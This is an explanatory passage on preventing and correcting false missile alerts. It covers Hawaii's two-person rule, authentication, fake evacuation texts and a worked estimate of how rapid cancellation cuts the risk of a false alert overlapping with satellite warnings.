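Public alerts carry official authority, so they need stricter controls than social-media posts. After the false alert in 2018, Hawaii required two people to send any missile alert or test, and prepared a cancellation message that staff could send at once. A law passed in December 2019 gave the US federal government the main responsibility for warning the public of missiles, which puts the decision closer to the people who have sensor data. Requiring a second person may delay a real warning by several seconds, which is little when people would have about 15 minutes before a missile from North Korea arrived.

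Authentication, an electronic check that a message comes from an authorised sender, can stop an outsider from injecting a false alert. But the Hawaii alert did come from an authorised sender, and the messages that hackers sent through the Russian and Ukrainian apps in November 2026 appeared to users to come from one too. Fake text messages, such as the evacuation order in South Korea, never enter the alert system. The best defence against them is for the authorities to name in advance one place where every genuine order will also appear.

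Rapid cancellation works whatever the cause. Japan's broadcaster corrected its alert in about five minutes, compared with 38 in Hawaii. At the illustrative rate of 150 worrying satellite indications a year, the chance that one would overlap with a five-minute false alert is:

150 × (5 + 3.5) / 525,600 ≈ 0.0024

or about one in 412, compared with one in 84 for Hawaii's. The cancellation should go out through the same channel as the alert, so that it reaches the same people. It should also go to other nuclear states, whose officers may have seen the alert and wondered what prompted it. The United States could send it to Moscow through the risk reduction centres, but it has no equivalent route to Pyongyang.
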